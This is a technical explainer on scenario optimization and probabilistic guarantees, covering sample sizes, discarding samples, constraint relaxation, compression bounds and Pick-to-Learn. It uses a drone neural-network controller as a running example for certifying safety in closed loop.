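Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example of how much ignoring rare cases can improve a design. The engineer minimizes x, which must be at least a million in one scenario out of a million and at least zero in all others. The robust design must satisfy every scenario, so its x is a million, but accepting a one-in-a-million risk of violating the constraint lowers x to zero.

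### When fewer than d variables count

The formula uses d only as an upper limit on the number of support constraints, so any smaller valid limit can replace it. Calafiore defines Helly's dimension ζ as the smallest limit that holds with probability one for every N, so ζ can be used in place of d. If every sample leaves a workable design, ζ is at most d.

Without that assumption, ζ can be d + 1, and Calafiore used this to correct a remark in Campi and Garatti's paper. His counterexample has one design variable and a fair coin. Heads requires x ≥ 1, and tails requires x to lie between −2 and −1. A solution exists when two tosses agree, which happens half the time, but it fails whenever the other face comes up, so its risk is 0.5. The probability of obtaining a solution with risk above 0.4 is therefore 0.5, while the formula with d = 1 gives only 0.6² = 0.36. In a problem with ten variables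 and the drone's values of ε and β, using d + 1 instead of d raises N from 3,260 to 3,431.

Computing ζ exactly is usually very difficult, so researchers look for bounds that follow from the structure of a problem. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2012) uses the fact that a constraint may leave some directions in the design space free. Suppose the drone follows a plan of ten commands, each a single number. A limit on its position after the third command involves only the first three commands. This limit has a support rank of at most 3, meaning that it restricts the design in at most three independent directions. It can supply at most three support constraints, so it needs 1,905 scenarios instead of 3,260.

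The method draws a separate sample for each limit and allows each limit its own ε, so each guarantee covers only one limit. If the drone has ten limits with ε = 0.01 each, the probability of breaking at least one of them could be as high as 10%.

The way uncertainty enters the constraints can also reduce the number of samples needed. Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues (2015), in *On the Sample Size of Random Convex Programs with Structured Dependence*, consider minimizing h subject to ‖Ay − b‖ + δ ≤ h, where δ is a single random number and y can contain any number of design variables. Only the largest sampled δ affects the solution, so ζ = 1. The support rank doesn't reflect this, since the constraint involves every variable.

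More generally, they prove that ζ ≤ r(k + 1) for r constraints if each is a constant plus a weighted sum of k uncertain numbers, with weights that may depend on the design. If one drone requirement depended in this way only on payload mass and a steady wind speed, ζ would be at most 3, however many gains the engineer tuned. A full scenario with 3,012 uncertain numbers gives a limit of 3,013, which is no use for a ten-variable design. The engineer can use whichever limit is smallest.

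### Counting the weights of a neural network

If training Eschmann and colleagues' 2,084-parameter drone network were a convex scenario program, the theorem would require about 231,000 training flights at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. A holdout test of the finished network needs 1,375 flights at the same levels. With 10,000 training flights, the theorem would guarantee only that the risk is below about 23%. A network with a million weights would need more than 100 million training flights at ε = 0.01.

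With fewer flights than weights, the theorem gives no guarantee, because the sum includes every possible value of i and the bound is exactly 1 for any ε. With N = d, the bound is 1 − εᵈ, which is hardly better. Collecting more data may not solve the problem. Campi and colleagues observe that designers with more data tend to choose larger and more complex designs, so d grows along with N.

This doesn't mean that the network is unsafe. The formula allows for a fully supported problem, in which the solution depends on as many scenarios as there are weights. A trained network may depend on far fewer flights, but we can't tell how many from the number of weights. The theorem also covers only a true optimum, which training rarely finds. Without convexity, there can be more than d support constraints, so the figure of 231,000 flights is not a valid guarantee for a real network.

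Only the numbers that the engineer chooses using the sampled scenarios count towards d, so weights she trained beforehand on separate data don't. If she freezes the network and uses fresh flights only to set a drift limit, d is 1, however many weights the network has.

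## What is gained and lost by discarding some of the samples?

The convex scenario theorem covers designs that work in every sampled flight, even though a chance constraint allows some flights to fail, so a few extreme flights can determine the design. If one of the drone's 3,260 gust records contains a violent squall, the gains and the drift limit must accommodate it. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) points out that such outliers shrink the set of workable designs, and that the average risk of the resulting design can be far below ε.

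A one-variable example in Campi and Garatti (2010), *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, shows how much performance can be lost by keeping every sample. The task is to find the smallest x that is at least as large as a random number in 80% of cases. The random number is uniform between 0 and 1, so the best answer is 0.8. An engineer who doesn't know the distribution could set x to the largest of 15 samples. The risk, meaning the chance that a new random number exceeds x, is then above 20% with probability 3.5%, and x averages 0.94. If she instead draws 552 samples, discards the 93 largest and sets x to the largest that remains, the risk is above 20% with the same probability, but x averages 0.83.

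### Removing the worst flights

In sampling-and-discarding, the engineer draws N scenarios, removes k of them by any rule she likes, and optimizes over the rest. The final design must fail in all k removed scenarios. If it passes one of them, she can put that scenario back and remove another. For a convex program with d variables, the risk is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

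Calafiore proved the same bound in *Random Convex Programs*. The sum is the binomial tail B(N, ε, k + d − 1), so removing k scenarios has the same effect on it as adding k design variables, but removal also introduces the factor in front of the sum.

Campi and Garatti tried the method on 2,000 random points, looking for the narrowest strip around a cubic curve that contains them. This problem has five variables. They removed points greedily and used β = 10⁻¹⁰ for each strip:

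| Points removed | Strip width | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 30 | 3.46 | 5.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

The first ten removals narrow the strip by 29%, while the last ten, from 80 to 90, narrow it by only 4%. The user can look at all ten strips before choosing one, because their error probabilities add up to only 10⁻⁹. An engineer who estimates a tube around sampled trajectories can drop outlying runs for the same reason.

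Discarding samples either weakens the guarantee or requires a larger sample to maintain it. With 8,905 flights, the engineer of the ten-variable drone controller can keep them all and claim a risk of at most 0.37%, or remove 20 and claim at most 1%, with β = 10⁻⁶ in both cases. The finished controller fails in all 20 removed flights, so before accepting it she should check whether those flights all contain the same kind of squall.

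### Ten million possible designs

The factor C(k + d − 1, k) comes from the freedom to choose which flights to remove after seeing them. Suppose first that the engineer picks the k flights before looking at the data. Her design then depends only on the other N − k flights, and the k removed flights are fresh tests of it. A design with risk v fails all of these tests with probability vᵏ. The probability that its risk exceeds ε and that it also fails in all k removed flights is therefore

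∫ from ε to 1 of vᵏ dF(v),

where F is the distribution of the risk of a design based on N − k flights. The convex scenario theorem gives the worst case for F, a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − k − d + 1. Since she really picks the flights afterwards, Campi and Garatti add this probability up over all C(N, k) groups that she could have removed. The total is the binomial tail multiplied by C(k + d − 1, k).

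In a fully supported problem, this factor is also the number of different designs she could end up with. Each is optimal for the flights that remain after k of the N are removed, and fails in exactly those k. For d = 10 and k = 20, there are 10,015,005 such designs. The bound holds even if her removal rule always selects the riskiest design. With one variable there is only one such design, so the factor is 1 and the bound reduces to the one used for calibration in conformal prediction.

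The factor of ten million has the same effect as lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³. Because N depends on β only through its logarithm, the number of flights the drone's engineer needs at ε = 0.01 rises only from 6,338 to 8,905. Campi and Garatti also show that a bound covering every removal rule can't be smaller than the binomial tail alone, but they leave open how much of the factor is necessary.

A smaller limit on the number of support constraints also reduces the factor. Schildbach and colleagues replace d with the support rank. The drone's position after its third command has a support rank of at most 3, so removing 20 flights gives a factor of only 231.

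### Discarding in batches

*On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) eliminates the factor in front of the bound by fixing the removal rule in advance, so the engineer no longer chooses which flights to discard. She solves the program with all N flights, removes the d flights that support the solution, and repeats this with the remaining flights until she has removed k in total, where k must be a multiple of d. The probability that the final design's risk exceeds ε is then at most B(N, ε, k + d − 1).

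The proof uses compression, which means recovering a design from a small subset of its data. For the drone, this subset consists of the two removed batches of ten flights and the ten flights that support the final design, 30 in all. Running the procedure on those 30 flights alone gives the same three designs in the same order as running it on the full data, and no other group of 30 does so. A theorem from learning theory gives the exact distribution of the probability that a new flight would change this sequence. Any new flight in which the final design fails would change the sequence, so the same distribution bounds the design's risk.

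The bound is exact when the reverse also holds, meaning that every new flight that would change an earlier design also makes the final one fail. An example is finding the shortest interval that contains N random numbers, where each round removes the two end points. A number outside an earlier interval is also outside the later ones, because they lie inside it. In general, Romao and colleagues require every program in the sequence to be fully supported, and every flight that supports one design to make all possible later designs fail. They give no method for checking the second condition.

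Calafiore (2026) gives a different proof of the same bound in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*. He says the older bound has its factor because it covers a wider class of removal rules.

The average risk depends much more on the removal rule. With batch removal it is at most (k + d)/(N + 1), or 0.47% for the drone with 6,338 flights. For arbitrary rules, *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) multiplies this expression by the same factor. Here that factor is ten million, so the bound is far above 1 and does not limit the average risk.

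Batch removal can discard flights needlessly, though. It removes all d support flights, even if some of the removals barely lower the cost, and the final design may still work in some of the removed flights. If a program has fewer than d support constraints, the procedure fills the batch with other flights in an order fixed beforehand, and removing those may not improve the design at all.

Romao and colleagues tested the method on a production-planning problem with ten variables and 2,000 scenarios. At ε = 0.08, the new bound allowed more removals than the old one and improved the cost by about 4%. It gave no improvement at ε = 0.03 and below. They caution that a comparison with greedy removal would depend on the problem.

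### The work of choosing

The best k flights to discard are those whose joint removal lowers the cost most, but Chamanbaz and colleagues note that finding them is a mixed-integer problem, which may be hard to solve. Greedy removal discards one flight at a time, trying each support constraint and removing the one that lowers the cost most. Schildbach and colleagues expect this to work almost as well as the best choice in most practical problems.

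They also describe a cheaper rule, which removes the constraint with the largest Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the cost would fall if the engineer loosened that constraint slightly, and solvers usually compute it anyway. To remove 20 flights from the ten-variable drone problem at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the rules compare as follows:

| Removal rule | Programs to solve | Flights needed |
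|---|---|---|
| Best choice, trying every group of 20 | about 4 × 10⁶⁰ | 8,905 |
| Greedy | 221 | 8,905 |
| Largest multiplier | 21 | 8,905 |
| Batches of ten | 3 | 6,338 |

Greedy removal requires solving more optimization programs than batch removal, and the gap grows with the number of scenarios removed. To remove 100 scenarios, Romao and colleagues count 1,101 programs for greedy removal and 11 for batch removal.

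### Paying for violations

Constraint relaxation avoids the choice altogether by letting any flight break the limit at a price. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, write the program as

minimize c(x) + ρ Σᵢ ξᵢ over x in X and ξᵢ ≥ 0, subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ ξᵢ for i = 1, …, N.

Here c(x) is the quantity the original program minimizes, and ξᵢ is the amount by which flight i exceeds the limit. For the drone, this is the distance in metres beyond the one-metre zone. The engineer sets the penalty weight ρ. At ρ = 0 the flights have no effect on the design, and as ρ grows the program approaches the original scenario program, which allows no violations. If c and f are convex in x, so is the relaxed program, and she solves it once for each value of ρ she wants to try.

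Once the engineer has discarded a flight, the objective is the same whether the drone drifts two centimetres too far in it or five metres. But the relaxed program penalises the five-metre drift 250 times as heavily as the two-centimetre one, so the squall still influences the design.

Relaxation also helps when no controller can meet a fixed limit in every sampled flight. The original program then has no solution, but the relaxed program always has designs that satisfy its constraints. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for scenario optimization, includes relaxation as an option and warns that a very small ρ can still leave the relaxed program without an optimum if the set of designs is unbounded.

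The engineer can't predict how many flights will exceed the limit, so the guarantee depends on what she observes. The observed failure rate alone is too optimistic, since the optimizer has adapted the design to these particular flights. Garatti and Campi use the complexity s\* instead. They count every flight that exceeds the limit, and then add the smallest number of other flights needed to obtain the same x from the program. With confidence 1 − β, the risk is at most ε(s\*), where ε(k) is the solution v between 0 and 1 of

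C(N, k)(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/N) Σₘ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ C(m, k)(1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

for k < N, and ε(N) = 1. Suppose 20 of 6,338 flights exceed the limit and the solution needs ten others. Then s\* = 30, and with β = 10⁻⁶ the bound is about 1.1%, compared with 1% for removing 20 flights in batches. The formula doesn't require a convex problem.

Finding the smallest number of extra flights exactly can take a lot of computation, but a simple scan gives a number at least as large. The engineer drops the flights that meet the limit one at a time and puts a flight back only if x changes without it. Since ε(k) increases with k, an overestimate of s\* still gives a valid bound. Comparing M values of ρ can raise the total error probability, but to no more than Mβ.

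Machine learning already used this kind of program. A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes of data with a boundary and penalizes points that are on the wrong side of it or too close to it. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) describes relaxation as the core of all support vector methods. *Scenario optimization with relaxation* (Campi and Garatti, 2020) derived guarantees for several of these methods from the earlier convex theory.

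### How close is the result to the true optimum?

As the sample grows, the engineer can discard a share of flights that approaches ε. Campi and Garatti derive a sufficient condition from their bound:

k ≤ εN − d + 1 − √(2εN ln((εN)ᵈ⁻¹/β)).

The square root grows more slowly than εN, so its share of the total shrinks. For the drone at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the condition gives:

| Flights N | Removals k | Share removed |
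|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 601 | 0.60% |
| 1,000,000 | 8,600 | 0.86% |
| 10,000,000 | 95,144 | 0.95% |

The cost also approaches the best possible value if the engineer always removes the best group of k flights. In a large sample of N flights, the lowest-cost design with risk at most ε − ν, for some small margin ν, fails in at most about (ε − ν)N of them. If that is no more than k, the engineer could remove those flights and obtain a design that costs no more than this one, so removing the best group of k flights does at least as well.

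For both guarantees to hold, k must be somewhat above (ε − ν)N and somewhat below εN. The gap between these limits is νN, which grows faster than the random fluctuations, so a suitable k always exists once N is large enough. She can then choose a smaller ν with a larger N. In the one-variable example, removing 93 of 552 samples puts x between 0.80 and 0.85 with probability 86%.

The cost converges to the true optimum only if the best achievable cost doesn't jump at ε. In Calafiore and Campi's example with the one-in-a-million scenario, the optimum is zero when the permitted risk is exactly one in a million, but lowering that risk by even a tiny margin ν raises the optimum to a million.

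For the drone, suppose the engineer wants a design with a risk of at most 1% and an objective value no worse than that of the best design with a risk of 0.9%. Campi and Garatti's closed-form formulas then require about 4.5 million flights and the optimal removal of about 42,000 of them. Campi and Garatti acknowledge that optimal removal can be impractical. Greedy and batch removal are practical, but they don't guarantee such an objective value.

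## What can be guaranteed when the design problem is not convex?

Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Swapping two internal units of the drone's network, along with their connections, leaves every motor command unchanged. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks generally gives a different controller, often a much worse one. The proof that a convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints relies on averaging designs, so it doesn't apply here.

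### One variable and six support constraints

Suppose the engineer only has to choose the drone's cruising altitude from a set of numbered layers. Every flight meets turbulence in one layer, and she picks the lowest layer in which no sampled flight met turbulence. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, analyse this rule with whole numbers in place of layers. If six flights met turbulence in layers 0 to 5, one in each, the drone cruises in layer 6, and removing any one flight would move it to a lower layer. All six flights are therefore support constraints, although there is only one design variable, and sixty flights could give sixty.

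If a seventh flight also has turbulence in layer 3, removing either of the two layer-3 flights doesn't change the solution, so neither is a support constraint. But with only the five support constraints, the drone would come down to layer 3. The problem is therefore degenerate, meaning that its support constraints alone don't reproduce the solution. Adding either layer-3 flight to the five does reproduce it, and every flight in the resulting group of six is needed. The complexity s\*, the size of the smallest group that reproduces the solution, is six.

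Degeneracy is common in non-convex problems, whereas in a convex problem it requires a coincidence, such as the boundary of an extra constraint passing exactly through the optimal design.

### Solve first, then count

With no limit on the number of support constraints known in advance, the engineer can wait until she has a design and then count. She fixes a function ε(k) beforehand, solves the problem, finds s\* and claims a risk of at most ε(s\*). The guarantee becomes

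Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε(s\*)} ≤ β.

The risk level now depends on the data, so she can't work out beforehand how many flights will be enough for ε = 0.01. If the bound turns out too high, she can reject the design or collect more flights and start again.

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, developed this approach for convex problems. They drew 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions and computed the smallest sphere containing them. The centre and radius make 101 design variables, and with β = 10⁻⁶ the convex scenario theorem gives an upper bound of 15.17% on the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere. Only 28 points determined the sphere, and using this number of support constraints lowered the bound to 6.71%. The true probability was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of support constraints stayed between 20 and 43, and the bound held every time.

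Campi and Garatti show that substituting 28 for d in the convex formula, which would give 5.97%, is not valid in general. The number of support constraints is random, and the samples that produce few of them may also be the ones that produce risky designs. A simple solution to a complex problem therefore has a slightly weaker guarantee than a solution to a simple problem. In this example the difference is less than one percentage point.

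Their proof assumes that the problem is non-degenerate, which rules out most non-convex problems. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) drops both convexity and non-degeneracy. Its theory requires only that the design works in all the sampled flights, so the design may come from an algorithm that stops before reaching the optimum.

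The argument applies the hidden holdout tests from the convex case to groups of every size k, each with its own risk level ε(k). Adding up the error probabilities shows that the guarantee holds if

Σₖ₌₀ᴺ⁻¹ C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ = β, with ε(N) = 1.

Giving each of the N terms an equal share of β leads to

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)).

To find a small group, Campi and colleagues suggest a greedy scan, which drops flights one at a time, as for relaxed designs.

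This theory gives looser bounds because it adds up the error probabilities of an enormous number of groups, even though only a few of them could produce the final design.

### The function ε(k)

Campi and Garatti removed the non-degeneracy assumption without this loss in 2025. They require the rule that turns flights into a design to meet three conditions:

- The order of the flights makes no difference.
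- Adding flights in which the design already works leaves it unchanged.
- Adding at least one flight in which it fails changes the design.

Any rule that finds the global minimum of a cost subject to the sampled constraints, and breaks ties in a fixed way, meets these conditions by the same reasoning as in the leave-one-out argument. The conditions don't require the design to work in every sampled flight, so the theory also covers constraint relaxation.

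The bound is the one already used for relaxed designs, where v = ε(k) solves

C(N, k)(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/N) Σₘ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ C(m, k)(1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ,

and ε(N) = 1. A computer solves this quickly by bisection, but the case k = 0 is easy enough to do by hand. Take N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁶. The binomial coefficients are all 1, and the sum is a geometric series:

(1 − v)⁵⁰⁰ = (10⁻⁶/500) · (1 − (1 − v)⁵⁰⁰)/v.

The bracket on the right is almost exactly 1, so (1 − v)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹/v. Taking logarithms gives

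−500 ln(1 − v) ≈ 20.03 + ln v.

Substituting a first guess of v = 0.03 into the right-hand side gives 16.52, and solving the left-hand side for v gives 0.0325. Repeating the step gives 0.0327, and further repetitions don't change the first three significant digits, so the bound is about 3.3%.

If a fixed controller is tested on 500 fresh flights and never fails, the bound v solves (1 − v)⁵⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁶, which gives about 2.7%. The two equations differ only by a factor of 500v, or about 16, in the error probability. This factor arises because the engineer didn't know beforehand that k would be zero.

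With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the 2018 formula and the sharper function compare as follows:

| Complexity k | 2018 formula | ε(k) from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 11 | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| 28 | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 16.1% |
| 500 | 75.8% | 59.0% |

Even without any degeneracy, the sharper function would not be much smaller. But degeneracy does invalidate the convex formula, even in problems where s\* never exceeds a known d. Suppose each flight meets a gust from the left or the right with equal probability, and no two gusts are exactly alike. One expensive design works in every flight. For any single gust, a cheaper design works only in that gust, and for any pair of one left and one right gust, a cheaper design works only in those two. Two gusts from the same side force the engineer to choose the expensive design, so s\* is never more than 2.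 With N = 2 flights, the gusts come from opposite sides half the time, and the chosen design then fails in every new flight. The probability that the risk exceeds 0.9 is therefore 0.5, while the convex formula with d = 2 allows only 0.19. The new function gives ε(2) = 1 in this case, which is correct but uninformative.

### Why compression gives a guarantee

The proof uses compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth brought into learning theory in 1986. In *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (2014), Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros connected it with the scenario approach for designs that agree with all the data. In *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023), Campi and Garatti then studied compression separately from any particular design problem.

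A compression function c selects a subset c(U) from any set of flights U. It is preferent if removing flights that it didn't select never changes its selection. In symbols, if c(U) = T, then c(V) = T whenever T ⊆ V ⊆ U. For an optimal design, c can select the smallest group of flights that reproduces the design and break ties by a fixed rule. This function is preferent because removing unselected flights doesn't change the design or create new groups to choose from.

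The theory bounds the probability that adding a new flight to the selected ones would change the selection. If the design fails in the new flight, both the design and the selection have to change. The risk is therefore no larger than this probability.

The original proof required an optimization over infinitely many dimensions. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, replaced it with a counting argument. Let q(k, m) be the probability that, out of m flights, c selects exactly the first k and the probability of change exceeds ε(k). Every group of k flights is equally likely to play this role, so the total probability of a wrong bound is

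Σₖ₌₀ᴺ⁻¹ C(N, k) q(k, N).

The term k = N is missing because a bound of 1 is never wrong. Two inequalities are then enough:

- For any m, Σₖ C(m, k) q(k, m) ≤ 1, since the left-hand side is itself a probability.
- q(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ε(k)) q(k, m). For c to go on selecting the first k flights, the next flight must leave the selection unchanged, and here that has probability at most 1 − ε(k).

Using the second inequality repeatedly gives q(k, N) ≤ (1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵐ q(k, m) for every m from k to N − 1. For each k, we take a weighted average of these inequalities, with weights

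(β/N) · C(m, k)/C(N, k) · (1 − ε(k))ᵐ⁻ᴺ.

The weights add up to 1 exactly when ε(k) solves the equation above, so this is where the equation comes from. With these weights, the probability of a wrong bound is at most

(β/N) Σₘ₌₀ᴺ⁻¹ Σₖ C(m, k) q(k, m).

By the first inequality, each of the N inner sums is at most 1, so the total is at most β.

### Pick-to-Learn

None of this yet covers ordinary neural network training, which usually adjusts the weights to reduce an average error over all the flights. Even a flight that the controller passes therefore shifts the weights slightly, which violates the second condition on the design rule. The 2018 theory would still apply if the trained network passed every sampled flight, but removing any flight during the greedy scan would probably change the weights, so the complexity would be N and the bound 100%.

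Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti solved this problem in 2023 with Pick-to-Learn, a loop around the training procedure that turns it into a preferent compression. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, adapted it to control. For the drone, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list T and an initial controller chosen without looking at the N flights.
2. Simulate the current controller in every sampled flight that is not on the list. If it passes them all, go to step 6.
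3. Otherwise, find the flight in which it does worst, for example the one with the largest drift.
4. Add this flight to the list.
5. Train the controller on the list alone, and go back to step 2.
6. Return the controller and the list.

With confidence 1 − β, the risk of the final controller is at most ε(k), where k is the length of the list.

This is a preferent compression because deleting flights that never made the list doesn't change the result. In every round, the flight that was worst before is still there and still the worst, so the loop picks the same flights in the same order and returns the same controller. If we add a new flight in which this controller fails, the loop either picks that flight before reaching the old final controller, or reaches that controller and can't stop because it fails in the new flight. The list changes in both cases, so the bound on the probability of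 change also bounds the risk.

The argument's only assumption about the training procedure is that the same list always produces the same controller, so the engineer should fix any random seeds beforehand. Training needn't find an optimum, and it can start from the previous round's weights, since those depend only on the earlier part of the list. The final controller may fail in some flights on the list, because the bound already counts all of them. The engineer can choose any measure of failure that ranks the flights without ties. A good measure picks informative flights early and keeps the list short.

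The initial controller can be a network she has already trained on other data. If it passes all 500 flights straight away, the list is empty and the bound is the 3.3% computed above.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. If Pick-to-Learn stopped with 150 of 10,000 flights on its list, the drone network's bound would be 2.3%, compared with the 23% that the convex formula would give if it applied.

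### What the loop costs

Those 150 flights would require 150 rounds of training, and the engineer would have to simulate about 1.5 million flights to find the worst one in each round. She must also be able to replay each gust record with a new controller, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in real flight. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that the early rounds take little computation because the list is short, and that a few training steps from the previous weights may be enough in later rounds. Adding several flights per round reduces the number of rounds and still allows a similar guarantee. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) replaces the exact ranking of the data with an approximate one.

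The list is not guaranteed to be short. Training the controller to handle one gust may make it lose the ability to handle another, or the network may be too small to pass every flight. In the worst case, the list includes all N flights and the bound is 100%. With 1,000 flights, a list of 100 already gives a bound of 16.1%.

An extended version of the algorithm lets the engineer stop early. She chooses a number M, adds M flights to the list, and counts the remaining flights in which the controller still fails. With confidence 1 − β, the risk is at most ε(k), where k is now the length of the list plus the number of these failures. If she stops after 20 additions with eight failures left among 1,000 flights, k is 28 and the bound is 6.7%. She can also try every M from 1 to N and choose the best result afterwards, but the bound on the total error probability then rises from β to Nβ.

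The same counting method works for requirements that were not used in training. The engineer can count how many flights outside the list drift more than one, two and five metres, and get a separate bound for each distance. All three bounds hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 3β.

The engineer could instead set some flights aside for a holdout test. With 1,000 flights, a list of 28 gives about the same bound as a test on 200 flights with no failures. Pick-to-Learn could choose its training flights from all 1,000, while the holdout test would leave only 800 for training. Paccagnan and colleagues argue that this matters when data are scarce, because withholding flights can make the controller worse.

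The advantage shrinks when data are plentiful. With 10,000 flights, the engineer could train on 8,625 and test on the other 1,375. If the controller passed every test flight, she could claim a risk of at most 1%. To match this, Pick-to-Learn would have to stop with at most 49 flights on its list. The holdout test also requires only one round of training, so it is the better choice if more flights are easy to simulate.

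### Can anyone improve the bound?

Paccagnan and Tirlea proved that the bound is tight, which had been an open question. They constructed preferent compressions for which the probability that the bound is wrong comes as close to β as desired.

Their examples use N random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The compression sorts them and keeps the smallest if it is at most ε(0) + η, for a tiny positive η. It then keeps the second smallest if it is at most ε(1) + η, and so on until a number fails its test. If it stops after keeping k < N numbers, a new number would change the selection exactly when it is at most ε(k) + η, so the probability of change is just above the bound, ε(k). The bound is therefore wrong whenever the compression keeps fewer than N numbers, and the probability that it does so approaches β as η shrinks to zero. In a simulation with N = 10 and β = 0.05, the compression kept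 all ten numbers in about 95% of the samples.

So preference alone can't justify a higher confidence for this function. But *Compression, Generalization and Learning* shows that if the engineer knows the problem meets two further conditions, the probability of change can be bounded from below as well as above.

Other choices of ε(k) are also reasonable, even though this one is tight. The counting proof gives each of its N values of m an equal share of β, and dividing β differently gives other valid functions. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, show that with equal shares the margin above k/N can shrink no faster than √(ln N/N). They instead assign all of β to the single value m = N − ⌊√N⌋, and the margin then shrinks like 1/√N, as it does when estimating the probability of a fixed event.

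This improves the theory, but Garatti and Campi acknowledge that their choice usually gives a worse bound for moderate N. For N = 1,000, k = 0 and β = 10⁻⁶, the new function gives a bound of about 36%, compared with 1.6% for the equal division.

They also prove that no valid bound of this kind can be below k/N if β is less than one half. An extreme example shows why the engineer has to count more than failures. If we draw random points on the edge of a circle and take the smallest convex region that contains them, the sample has no failures. But a new point on the circle almost certainly falls outside the region, however many points we drew, so the risk is 1. The complexity reveals the problem because every sampled point is a corner of the region, which makes s\* equal to N and the bound 100%.

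### When more data will never be enough

Some design rules don't improve with more data, as the circle example shows. Berger and Jungers call a rule PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if for every ε and β some sample size is large enough whatever the distribution P. When a rule's designs pass all the sampled flights, a finite VC dimension was well known to be sufficient to make the rule PAC, and so was a fixed limit on the size of the compressed sample. Berger and Jungers proved that neither condition is necessary.

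As a counterexample to the first condition, they constructed a convex program with two variables and an infinite VC dimension, which is PAC by the convex scenario theorem. The altitude rule is a counterexample to the second. Its complexity is unbounded, since keeping the drone in layer 100 takes at least 100 flights. But each layer fails only in flights with turbulence in that layer, so the VC dimension is 1 and the rule is PAC.

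The altitude rule also shows how pessimistic a bound based on complexity can be. With 1,000 flights, s\* = 100 and β = 10⁻⁶, that bound is 16.1%, while a direct argument gives 1.8%. The probabilities of turbulence in the different layers add up to 1, so at most 1/v layers can have a risk above v. Each of those layers has no turbulence in all 1,000 flights with probability below (1 − v)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the probability that this happens for any of them is below (1/v)(1 − v)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 10⁻⁶ gives v = 1.8%. A long list from Pick-to-Learn therefore does not prove that a controller is dangerous.

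Berger and Jungers also showed that a rule can be PAC only if its dVC dimension is finite. This dimension is the size of the largest set of scenarios such that, whichever of them the rule receives, its design works in exactly those and fails in the rest of the set. If the dimension is infinite, then for every N we can pick such a set with at least 2N scenarios and make them all equally likely. A sample of N scenarios contains at most half of the set, and the design fails in the rest, so its risk is at least one half. A finite dVC dimension is not sufficient, however, and they give a rule with a dimension of at most 2 that is not PAC.

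In a practical example, a path between two points must avoid a barrier at a random angle. One algorithm finds the shortest path of any shape that avoids all the sampled barriers. Its dVC dimension is infinite, so it is not PAC. If the barriers are all equally long, the reason is the same as in the circle example. The path runs straight between the tips of neighbouring sampled barriers, so a new barrier between them crosses it. The other algorithm finds the shortest parabola that avoids the sampled barriers. A single barrier that touches the parabola is enough to reproduce it, so the complexity is at most 1. With 1,000 sampled barriers and β = 10⁻⁶, the risk of a collision is at most about 2%.

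## How is a trained neural network controller certified in closed loop?

Engineers certify trained networks in three main ways. They can freeze the network and test it in new flights, train it to imitate a conventional controller that tolerates small errors, or use Pick-to-Learn to get the controller and its bound from the same flights.

### Freezing the network

Once trained, the network is a fixed controller, so the holdout test applies. Each fresh flight fails with the same probability V. If 1,375 fresh flights all succeed, the test certifies that V ≤ ε = 0.01 with confidence 1 − β, where β = 10⁻⁶. The required number of flights does not depend on how many weights the network has.

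In *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019) developed such tests for networks that steer a kite towing a boat. The wind and the kite's aerodynamics are uncertain, and the controller relies on a filter that estimates the state from noisy measurements. Each scenario contains the initial state, the filter's initial estimate and every later disturbance and measurement error, so the bound covers errors in both the filter and the network. Karg and colleagues summarize each simulated run as one number, such as the largest constraint violation, and use the worst value in the sample as the limit. They can also discard some of the worst runs if they fix the number beforehand.

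The bound covers only the simulated time. If the drone passes all its ten-second test flights, it could still crash in the eleventh second.

### Reusing the test flights after retraining

If the network fails its test, the engineer will want to retrain it and try again. With fresh flights each time, ten rounds would take about 17,300 flights. Karg and colleagues use the union bound instead, so M controllers can share one set of N flights if the engineer tests each at β/M. For ε = 0.01, a total β of 10⁻⁶ and no failures allowed, this gives:

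| Versions M | Flights needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,375 |
| 10 | 1,604 |
| 100 | 1,833 |
| 1,000 | 2,062 |

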